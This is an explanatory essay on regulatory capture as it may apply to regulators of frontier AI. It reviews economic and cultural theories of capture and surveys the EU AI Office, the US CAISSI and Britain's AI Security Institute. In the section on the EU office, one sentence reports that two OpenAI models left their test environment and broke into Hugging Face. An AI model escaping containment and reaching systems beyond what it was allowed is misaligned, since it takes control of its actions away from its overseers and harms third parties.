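# Regulatory capture when regulators depend on AI companies for expertise and tools

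## What regulatory capture is and who regulates advanced AI

Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on those who make or enforce the rules leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Scholars developed the idea by studying railways, airlines and broadcasting, and in the past few years politicians, executives and researchers have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, know more about those models than governments do and employ many of the people who could check them. A regulator is dependent on these companies if it cannot do part of its job without something they supply. Dependence may lead to capture, but it can also last for years without doing harm, so evidence of dependence alone does not establish capture.

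### The two conditions

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes two conditions for regulatory capture from earlier scholarship. A policy outcome must both go against the public interest and result from the industry's influence on policymakers.

A company can influence a regulator without capturing it. Suppose a government agency plans to test chatbots for dangerous advice about toxins, and its draft test uses only questions in English. In a private meeting, a developer's engineers show the agency that their model answers the same questions freely in Welsh, so the agency adds other languages. The company has privately influenced a rule that applies to it, but the change makes the public safer.

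Suppose instead that a parliament, short of money after a recession, cuts every agency's budget by a third, and the agency stops testing chatbots. Developers gain and the public loses, but this is a policy failure without capture because no developer had any part in the cut. If developers had lobbied for it, it would be capture, because Wei and colleagues count lax or selective enforcement and an agency without the money to act as outcomes, as well as the text of rules.

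The public-interest condition is the harder one to apply. Wei and colleagues decline to settle which AI policy outcomes would meet it, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for and some of its goals conflict. In an essay for ProMarket, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposes treating what a legislature wrote into statute as the public interest and looking for departures from it that favour the industry. This test is useful for an old agency with a detailed mandate but less so in a field where legislatures have written little. It also cannot detect influence on the statute itself.

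### What proof would need

An industry's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, point out that several generations of researchers have found correlations between agency decisions and industry wishes, but few could show that the correlations reflected capture. Officials may be representing firms as they represent other constituents, or they may have sound reasons to give weight to some feature of a firm. The public and the industry may also want the same thing, as they presumably do when a developer supports a ban on models that help people make nerve gas.

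Carpenter and Moss (2014) give an example in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book that contains that chapter. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms already complying with US limits on workplace cotton dust had stopped asking for changes to the limits. He presumed that they had come to value the limits because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive because American institutions make change difficult, or because the public supports it. Viscusi's explanation might still be right, but the fact that the firms stopped asking for changes doesn't prove it.

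Their own definition is stricter than that of Wei and colleagues. Capture, for Carpenter and Moss, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A full proof therefore has three parts:

- an account of the public interest definite enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
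- deliberate action by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Researchers very often skip the last part and offer a motive instead, which proves little, since nearly every regulated firm has one. Carpenter and Moss think the American case that comes closest to meeting the standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline market, but even there they find proof of intent and action elusive. They accept that such a high standard may cause people to miss real cases, but they think false alarms are far more common.

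Whether a regulator's dependence on companies counts as capture hinges mainly on whether capture requires intent. A regulator that works for years from one group of companies' data might drift toward those companies' view of the problem without anyone at the companies planning it. Under the stricter definition, this is capture only if the companies deliberately worked to bring it about, however bad the resulting rules are. The formal definition in Wei and colleagues requires only that the outcome result from industry influence, although their summary describes influence exerted "to achieve" it, which hints at purpose. The looser definition suits dependence better because the public suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. It also makes capture easier to allege, so it requires stronger evidence that industry influence caused the outcome.

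Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the good a regulation does, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. In ProMarket, Carpenter gives the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) oversight of medical devices as an example of weak capture, and few people would want to abolish the agency because of it.

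### Capture that raises barriers and capture that corrodes

Industry influence can make rules stricter or weaker. In the older account, which the economist George Stigler made famous in 1971, incumbents (firms already established in a market) obtain strict rules that keep newcomers out. Requiring a fifty-million-dollar licence to train large AI models would be an example if it added very little safety and incumbents had sought it. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms make a rule less strict, or its enforcement weaker, than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. An example would be a duty to report AI accidents with a threshold so high that no accident ever reaches it, if developers had pressed for that threshold.

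Most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has concerned corrosion. Carpenter and Moss include among their possible cases the rulings of two federal banking agencies, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. By contrast, Wei and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI who speak of capture mean only the barrier-raising kind. Companies themselves sometimes make the accusation when it suits their interests.

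Confusing the two matters in practice, because repealing a rule would fix capture that keeps competitors out but would complete capture that weakens regulation. Both can also happen at once. A test procedure modelled on what the largest developers already do could require almost nothing of them and a great deal of a small rival.

### Who oversees advanced AI

A regulator in the full sense has the power to demand documents, order changes and impose penalties. Some of the best-known public bodies in AI have none of these powers. They test models that developers choose to show them.

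The clearest regulator of frontier models is the European Commission's AI Office. The EU's AI Act placed duties on providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand technical documents and information (Article 91 of the Act), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and fine the provider (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office can also require a provider to take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

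The office has begun to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

A regulator can have legal power without much in-house capacity, meaning what it can find out and decide with its own staff, data, computing power and tools. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament,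 complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. National authorities, which will enforce many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, are further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was, a step due the previous August.

The American counterpart is a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name is in line with President Trump's campaign to have people say "SI" instead of "AI", described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing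 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers, voluntary standards, and evaluations that focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

CDO Magazine reported in June 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed such agreements, which provide for tests before and after a model's release (*Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*). Mehta notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) that the centre has no mandate to make developers report incidents or to take enforcement action if they do not.

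The rest of US federal policy on frontier models follows the same voluntary pattern. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 29 September it announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

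CAISSI's independence is in some doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year. NIST is taking comments on a draft of the centre's guidance until February 2027, so the same report is too sweeping when it says the centre stopped publishing its research. But in August, members of Congress began to ask why the centre's reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped appearing.

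The centre's official tasks are also in tension. It evaluates the companies' models for danger, but it also serves as the industry's main contact in government and represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Wei and colleagues say one possible outcome of capture is that an agency with a double mandate fulfils only half of it. Showing that this has happened to the centre would require evidence that its safety work is failing and that developers caused the failure. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is some evidence against capture.

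Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is also a testing body. It is part of the government's technology ministry and has no statutory power to demand a model, so it works by agreement with developers. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, according to Associated Press figures. The EU office does have the power to compel developers, but its evaluation unit is small.

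California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government by passing laws on frontier developers. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties in court, which makes the state a regulator in the full sense, but the attorney general's office is not a laboratory that can examine a model.

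Sector regulators have some of the strongest powers, but over a narrower field. The FDA can keep a medicine or medical device off the American market. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with its own dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. ABC News contrasts this practice with the voluntary testing of AI models. These agencies deal with AI when someone builds it into a product they already oversee. A general-purpose model offered to the public as a chatbot mostly falls outside their authority.

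### Forms of dependence

Any of these bodies can come to depend on developers. Regulators depend on them for knowledge when only the developer can explain what a model does or why it failed, and for staff when most people with the right skills work at those companies, have just left them or hope to join them. They depend on them for tools when officials analyse evidence and write documents with AI systems sold by the companies they regulate. Regulators delegate testing when they accept results from the developer or from an assessor the developer has picked. Safety claims about AI still rest on such results, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). Regulators delegate drafting when the companies that will have to follow a standard also write its text.

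## The economic theory: why regulators come to favour the firms they oversee

Economists usually explain capture as an exchange. A government can do things for an industry that no private party can, and the industry can supply votes, money and jobs in return. Stigler gave the classic version of this account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. The idea grew out of his research with Claire Friedland on electric utilities. According to ProMarket (2022), they found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers.

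Expertise plays almost no part in Stigler's account. Later economists added it, and their models show that an industry can get rules that suit it simply because it knows more than the regulator, even if it pays no one.

### What industries want from the state

Stigler argues that the state's distinctive asset is its power to coerce, and that an industry can profit from that power in four main ways. It can ask for a subsidy, such as the $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments that American airlines collected up to 1968, whether or not they carried mail. It can ask the state to keep new rivals out. It can seek curbs on substitutes and help for complements. Butter producers, in Stigler's example, want less margarine and more bread. Finally, it can ask the state to fix prices. This helps even where entry is closed, because licensed firms could otherwise expand, as a trucking firm can by buying more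 trucks, and compete away their gains.

Stigler thought that an industry with enough political power would usually choose control of entry over cash. His example was American quotas on imported oil, which by his figures cost the public $5 billion a year in higher prices, when the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. The industry preferred quotas because existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer that built a refinery.

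Voters were unlikely to throw out the quotas, even though the policy cost them twice what it was worth to the industry. The United States then had about 200 million people, so the quotas cost each of them roughly $25 a year, and few people will study oil policy to save $25. They also could not vote on the quotas separately, because an election bundles hundreds of questions into a choice between candidates. An oil company has millions at stake and every reason to follow the issue. A legislator who turns down ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, and the voters who would have paid for the ten favours are unlikely to notice. An industry can also offer a political party the votes and resources that Stigler says it needs to survive, such as campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

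Stigler expected very small industries to fail to win legislation, because seeking it is expensive whatever the industry's size. He conjectured that concentrated industries could invest the most in seeking it. Frontier AI developers are few and rich, so they fit that description well.

Stigler's theory is less clear about who gains within an industry. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so politics tends to give them more than the market would. The oil quotas allowed the smallest refiners to import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8%. If rules on AI came to favour the largest developers over smaller established ones, his reasoning about votes would not explain it, but the largest developers' superior knowledge might.

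### Trucks, barbers and the evidence

Stigler tested the theory on the limits that American states placed on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted low limits, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. He predicted that a state would allow heavier trucks if its farms had more trucks, if its railways carried freight over longer distances (where trucks were less of a threat), and if more of its roads had a high-quality surface. For four-wheel trucks, all three predictions held, and together the three factors accounted for half of the variation among 48 states. An extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the same factors explained only a quarter of the variation, and the link with road quality could easily have been due to chance.

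A state highway engineer might not count keeping heavy trucks off bad roads as evidence of capture, because a government that cared only about its citizens would do the same.

 

The length of the rail hauls is better evidence of railway influence, as is a rule in Texas and Louisiana that road safety can hardly explain. The rule limited trucks to a payload of 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

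Stigler's other test concerned occupational licensing, which restricts who can enter an occupation. For eleven occupations, from barbers to embalmers, he tested whether states had introduced licensing earlier where the occupation was larger and more of its members lived in big cities, where they could organise more easily. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all nine in the direction he predicted, but Stigler called the results "not robust". Licensed professions earned more on average than unlicensed ones in 1960 ($8,741 a year against $5,768), but licensing may raise incomes as well as result from them. Stigler assumed that the gap existed before licensing.

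A ProMarket essay criticises the tests as two brief case studies that used only the most basic regressions and did not check whether the results held under other methods. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, thought the economists' version of capture theory was the most promising one, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

Events in the 1970s further weakened the theory. The decade brought a wave of American regulation on health, safety and the environment, and Congress also voted to open the airlines to competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on regulation* (2022) quotes a retrospect in which the economist Sam Peltzman accepts that capture fits trucking and licensing, but adds that cases too awkward to dismiss as exceptions soon appeared. He calls environmental regulation perhaps the most prominent of these. Pollution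 limits impose heavy costs on a few firms and spread their benefits thinly over everyone, so by Stigler's logic the firms should have blocked them.

Conversable Economist suggests that capture may be more likely where a government sets prices and the conditions for entering a market. Requiring a licence to train AI models would be control of entry in Stigler's sense, whereas a duty to test models for dangerous abilities looks more like a pollution limit.

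### Why capture may stop halfway

Peltzman had already broadened the theory in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, the politician wants support from consumers as well as producers, and chooses the price that wins the most support overall. That price normally lies between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

The politician sets the price below the monopoly level because a small cut from that level takes much less from the firm than it gives to consumers. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and buyers take 1 − p units at price p. A monopolist would charge 0.50 and earn 0.25. If the politician lowers the price to 0.49, the firm loses only 0.0001, because profit is nearly flat around its peak, while consumers gain about 0.005, fifty times as much. Even a politician who values a dollar of profit ten times as much as a dollar in consumers' pockets would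 cut the price to about 0.47. One who values it twice as much would cut the price to 0.33.

Partial capture is easy to miss because firms can truthfully complain that a rule costs them money even when it is tilted in their favour. The revision also makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher who can choose the weights after seeing the price can fit almost any price between the two extremes.

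### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

Peltzman's model assumes that the politician knows everything that matters about the industry. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991), Laffont and Tirole dropped that assumption and asked what a firm would get from a regulator it won over. Their model has a firm, an agency that oversees it, and a Congress that writes the contracts for both. The firm knows how efficient its technology is, the agency sometimes finds out, and Congress learns only what the agency reports.

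In a simplified example, a firm can provide an essential service for $80 million if its technology is good and $100 million if it is bad. Congress cannot tell which is true and cannot risk losing the service, so it pays $100 million, and a firm with good technology keeps $20 million. If the agency obtains proof that the cost is $80 million and passes it on, the firm loses that $20 million. But the agency can claim to have found nothing, and Congress cannot contradict it, because some investigations really do find nothing. The agency's silence is therefore worth up to $20 million to the firm.

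Laffont and Tirole think outright bribes are uncommon. They put more weight on the hope of a later job in the industry, personal friendships, a firm's restraint in criticising the agency publicly, and help for the politicians who influence the agency. These are inefficient ways to reward officials. If it costs the firm $2 to give officials something they value at $1, it can offer them favours worth at most $10 million to them. Congress can match that with a $10 million reward for handing over the evidence and still save $20 million on the service.

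Congress can also make the secret less valuable by reimbursing the firm's actual costs. Good technology then no longer yields a hidden profit, but the firm has less reason to keep its costs down. In the full model, Congress both rewards the agency for evidence and weakens the firm's incentives to economise when the agency reports none. The firm pays no bribe in the solution. The harm comes from the precautions against collusion, so a researcher who looked only for payments would miss it.

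The model also implies that a group gains influence if it benefits from Congress's ignorance, because the agency's discretion consists in hiding information. In Laffont and Tirole's example, a firm pollutes as it produces. The firm wants Congress uninformed so that it can keep its hidden profit, and local environmentalists want the same because an uninformed Congress orders less production. The two groups are "objective accomplices", so their pressures on the agency do not cancel out. This result depends on the service being essential. If Congress can shut the firm down, stronger environmentalists may hurt the firm.

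Laffont and Tirole admit that their public-spirited Congress is an oversimplification, and it is nearly the opposite of Stigler's legislature. They also assume that the agency's chance of discovering the truth depends on its budget for investigation, which matters more for dependence. An agency with no such budget has no findings to conceal in exchange for money, so the firm doesn't need to spend anything to win it over. The firm keeps the $20 million even if the agency's officials are entirely honest.

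### How far a regulator can trust advice

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied advice given without payments. A better-informed sender reports to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The two want somewhat different things, and both know this.

Suppose a regulator must set the strictness of a testing rule for AI models on a scale from 0 to 1. The right strictness, s, is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and only the developer knows it. The regulator wants to set the rule at s. The developer wants it at s − b, where b measures how much laxer its preferred rule is. Each judges a rule by the square of its distance from the one it wants, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Without advice, the regulator does best to choose 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083.

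Let b be 0.1. If the regulator believed any number it heard, the developer would report s − 0.1. A regulator that understood this would add 0.1 back, and the developer would then subtract more. The regulator therefore cannot rely on an exact report, but it can believe a vaguer one that says only whether s is below or above 0.7. It then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above".

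The developer tells the truth because doing so gets it whichever of the two rules it prefers. At s = 0.7 it wants a rule of 0.6, which is exactly halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so it doesn't care which it gets. At s = 0.75 it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it prefers the stricter rule. Below s = 0.7 it prefers the laxer one. For other values of b, the dividing line t is the point where the developer's preferred rule, t − b, lies midway between t/2 and (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1/2 + 2b.

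The regulator's mean squared error falls to (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. The remaining error averages out to zero, because the rule is 0.35 seven times in ten and 0.85 three times in ten, which gives an average of 0.5, the same as the average of s. A wary regulator that only listens therefore sets less precise rules, but they don't drift toward the developer's side. A developer's admission that strict rules are needed is more informative than its assurance that lax rules will do, because the admission narrows s to a range of 0.3 and the assurance leaves a range of 0.7.

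Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, so the theorem stands. The closer the developer's interests are to the regulator's, the more precise its reports can be. With b = 0.05 the developer can credibly distinguish three intervals, but once b reaches 0.25 its reports give the regulator no useful information. Useful advice isn't guaranteed even when b is small, because a developer has no reason to choose its words carefully if the regulator ignores them.

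### When it pays to let the firm decide

The regulator could instead let the developer decide. With b = 0.1, the developer sets every rule at s − 0.1, which is 0.1 too lax. (Strictness can fall slightly below zero, for example through a subsidy.) The mean squared error is b squared, or 0.01, a third of the error when the regulator listens to the developer and sets the rule itself. Delegation causes the tilt toward lax rules, but it can still be the better choice for the regulator.

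| Developer's lean (b) | Regulator decides blind | Regulator listens, then decides | Developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

*Mean squared error of the rule, from the regulator's point of view.*

Wouter Dessein established the general result in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). Delegating to a better-informed agent is better than taking the agent's advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty of the person in charge. In the example, delegation stops being the better choice at b = 0.29. At b = 0.3, advice is worthless and delegating is worse than deciding without the agent's information.

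It is debatable whether delegation at b = 0.1 amounts to capture. Every rule favours the industry because of the industry's influence, but the regulator knew too little to serve the public better by keeping the decision. It would do better with more knowledge of its own. If its staff could narrow s to a third of the scale, its error would fall to about 0.009, slightly lower than under delegation, with no tilt towards the industry. The developer's unsupported claims would then add nothing, because even a lean of 0.1 is too large for credible advice within so narrow a range.

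A regulator could also delegate partially, by letting the developer decide subject to a veto, but the veto may backfire. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically leaves the person in charge worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A developer that fears a veto proposes what it expects to pass, so its proposal reveals less about s.

A minimum fixed in advance works better in the example. If b = 0.3 and the law sets a floor of 0.3 but lets the developer choose anything stricter, the error falls to 0.054, compared with 0.083 for a blind decision. The rules are still 0.12 too lax on average. Dessein also identified cases where delegating to an intermediary is best. If an intermediary with half the developer's bias decides after hearing the developer's report, the error at b = 0.3 is about 0.066.

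### What changes when the assumptions do

The example has only one expert. A second expert who also knows s can help a great deal, particularly if its bias runs in the opposite direction, because the regulator can compare the two reports and each expert has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations. Two developers that both want laxer rules are a weaker check, since they can coordinate what they report.

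The regulator in the example also cannot check anything. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik contrasts this kind of model with an approach begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. The regulator can then treat silence as a sign that the strictest rule is needed. A developer with s = 0.4 will prove it to avoid a rule of 1, and so will a developer with s = 0.9, so the regulator learns the true value of s across the whole scale. This works only if the regulator knows that the evidence exists. If the developer might not have run the test, it can withhold the result and claim to have no evidence, as the agency does in Laffont and Tirole's model.

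Penalties for lying fall between these cases. In Kartik's model, misreporting carries a penalty, which limits how much exaggeration is worthwhile. The developer may still slant its report, but a regulator that can predict the slant can correct for some of it and learn more than it would without the penalty.

The regulator can listen to the developer without tilting the rules only because it knows b and corrects for it. A regulator that wrongly assumes the developer shares its aims will take s − 0.1 at face value and write the same rules the developer would have written. Even a sophisticated decision-maker can accept advice as given. Deimen and Szalay describe a setting where this happens because the informed party honestly reports its conclusions but withholds the underlying observations. The informed party then gets its way, whoever holds formal authority. Officials who have come to see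 the problem as the industry does will also not look for a bias to correct.

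## Cognitive and cultural capture: how regulators come to think like the industry

An official can favor an industry without wanting a job there or hiding anything. In cognitive capture, the official adopts the industry's concepts and models and reasons with them. A bank supervisor who dislikes bankers is still vulnerable to this if she knows no way to measure risk except the banks' own statistical models. Cultural capture affects whom the official believes. A supervisor is vulnerable to it if she takes a banker's word over a consumer advocate's because she and the banker went to the same law school. Either supervisor may still make decisions that serve the public, in which case there is no regulatory capture.

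### Buiter's charge against the Federal Reserve

In August 2008, a year into the financial crisis, Willem Buiter, an economist who had helped set interest rates at the Bank of England, told the US Federal Reserve's annual symposium that Wall Street had captured the Fed. "The Fed listens to Wall Street and believes what it hears," he said, according to a Bloomberg report that appears in *The Fed's Fatal Attraction with Wall Street Is a Source of Policy Error* (Jesse's Crossroads Cafe, 2008). He called this cognitive regulatory capture, meaning that officials had absorbed the industry's aims and its view of reality "as if by osmosis". He did not allege bribes or threats.

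Buiter cited the Fed's actions as evidence. On 21 January 2008, with American markets closed for a holiday, European share prices plunged. The Fed held an unscheduled meeting and cut its main interest rate by three quarters of a percentage point. He could find no news to explain the cut except the falling prices and the fear they caused in the financial sector.

Buiter also objected to the terms of the Fed's emergency loans. Investment dealers could borrow against securities valued by their own agent, a clearing bank. He thought this invited the dealer and the bank to pass off bad securities as good ones. When JPMorgan Chase took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns, the Fed lent $29 billion against some of Bear's worst assets, and JPMorgan stood to lose only the first $1 billion. Buiter argued that the Fed had clearly better options each time, and that its closeness to Wall Street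 was a key reason it did not choose them.

This is inferred from outcomes, without direct evidence of how officials formed their views. Buiter conceded that rate cuts are hard to interpret. Falling share prices make people poorer and can signal a coming slump, so a central bank that didn't care about shareholders might also cut rates. He thought the Fed had cut rates by more than these effects justified, but he gave no estimate. Alan Blinder, a former Fed vice chairman, defended the Fed in the same session, and the Atlanta Fed's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008) describes his reply as forthright and witty.

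Later events also weakened Buiter's charge that Wall Street had exaggerated how much its troubles would hurt the wider economy. Three weeks after he made it, Lehman Brothers failed, and the recession became the worst in the United States since the 1930s. The Fed may have believed Wall Street on this point because Wall Street was right. Buiter's complaint about collateral holds up better, since fear of a recession is a poor reason to let a borrower's agent price the security for a loan.

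### Kwak's three channels

Buiter favoured a social-psychological explanation for the Fed's behaviour but did not work it out in detail. The law professor James Kwak attempted a detailed one in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. The chapter describes three channels through which an industry can influence regulators who have nothing to gain: group identity, status and relationships.

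People tend to trust members of their own group, even when they were assigned to it by chance. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. Kwak argues that American bank regulators tended to see themselves as part of the bankers' group. Until 2010 no federal agency had consumer protection as its main job, so few people became bank regulators in order to protect borrowers. That year, staff setting up the new consumer agency visited a large bank, and an executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person worked for the bank's regulator, but replied, "No, I'm one of you."

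How regulators see themselves can affect policy even when they share the same goals for the public. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, a federal bank regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. One could argue that freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee limits makes credit cheaper overall. An official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will accept that argument more easily than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary consumers.

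The second channel is status, which can sway people even when it is irrelevant to the decision. In one experiment, researchers called some participants "stars", supposedly for their scores on a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Finance had wealth and glamour, and by the 1990s it also had advanced mathematics and several Nobel laureates. Regulators setting banks' capital requirements could keep an old rule that treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong, or accept statistical models that they might not understand but that famous economists supported. Kwak grants that academic support may be a good guide to whether a theory is correct, but argues that adopting the latest theory also gave officials prestige.

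Relationships influence regulators because people want to keep the good opinion of those they will meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that cashiers' speed depended on the speed of colleagues who could watch them from behind, but not when they seldom shared a shift. Gary Gensler, then head of the US derivatives regulator, estimated in 2011 that more than 90% of his agency's 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions and corporations. Consumer groups rarely have the staff to meet regulators that often. Officials can win over their critics in the same way. After a meeting at the Treasury in 2009, the blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote that he felt more sympathy for the people he had met and so had "been corrupted, a little". Kwak, who went to a similar meeting, notes that attendees received no material benefit except cookies.

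Most of this psychology comes from studies of students, soldiers and shop workers, and Kwak extends it to regulators by analogy. He doubts that it would be practical to isolate these effects in real policymaking. He also accepts that they are permanent features of human life, so they cannot alone explain why American regulators relaxed so many rules in the two decades before the crisis. Presidents who favoured deregulation had appointed officials who already agreed with them before meeting any bank lobbyists. Kwak claims that cultural capture contributed to the deregulation, and that it contributed more as finance became harder to understand and the pay gap between banks and agencies widened.

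If he is right, the effect is also hard to undo. An official who holds a belief partly because of the people she spends time with may not know where it came from. Argument will not easily change her mind, and neither will money, though a better offer would make a corrupt official switch sides.

### Persuasion or capture

In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about the chapter, Kwak (2013) says the hard part of writing it was distinguishing cultural capture from plain ideology. Cultural capture is at least as hard to distinguish from learning, because an official who changes her mind after talking to people who know more than she does has done what a good official should do. In the CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative?*, most of the finance executives interviewed thought the media had exaggerated capture and that regular contact with industry was vital to effective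 regulation. They have an interest in that conclusion, but a regulator that never spoke to banks would know less about them.

Kwak accepts that officials may have been sincerely persuaded that free financial markets served the public. But he argues that sincerity doesn't explain why officials would believe a theory that experts dispute and few officials can check. Officials who cannot follow the mathematics rely on other signals, such as how much they trust the speaker. If that trust comes from a shared background rather than a record of being right, the industry gains an advantage that the quality of its arguments does not justify.

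This explains how persuasion could mislead officials but doesn't show that it did. Deferring to experts is sensible if they are usually right, but it becomes a mistake when officials trust an expert just as much whether or not the expert has money at stake.

In principle, researchers could test for that mistake with an experiment. They could send several hundred officials a memo arguing that a new AI model is safe to release, and send other officials a memo arguing that it is dangerous. Each copy would carry the name of either a frontier developer or a university, chosen at random. Because the developer knows more about the model, its name could reasonably make both memos more convincing. But it should add much more weight to the warning, which could hurt the developer's sales, than to the reassurance. If it adds the same weight to both, officials are trusting the developer without accounting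 for its interest. Over a longer period, researchers could also check whether officials change position when the industry does, even though the evidence has stayed the same.

The memo experiment would detect cultural capture better than cognitive capture. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, one of the world's leading finance scholars, warned the Fed's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Kwak recounts that the Fed's vice chairman and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticised him, and that Fed policy did not change. Rajan had status and was speaking at the Fed's own event, so a lack of standing is a poor explanation for this response. More likely, his argument did not fit the theory his listeners already held, although they may simply have weighed it and disagreed.

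Public comments on proposed rules show some of the information regulators have to work from. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After removing very short comments, duplicates and some other material, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through written comments alone.

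But it measures what people sent, not what officials believed. Earlier research on federal rules in general, reviewed by Tran and colleagues, found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on the final text. If businesses cite less and still get more of what they want, something other than cited evidence must be helping them. It may be status and familiarity, but it may also be the threat of a lawsuit or private data on costs, which a company can submit without citing anyone. An agency's stated reasons are also a poor guide to what influenced a rule. A study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 found that in about two thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text.

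### Prestige and vocabulary in AI policy

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble industry staff and know them socially, where the industry has high status and a social purpose officials can identify with, and where the issues are technical. Frontier AI meets these conditions at least as well as finance did.

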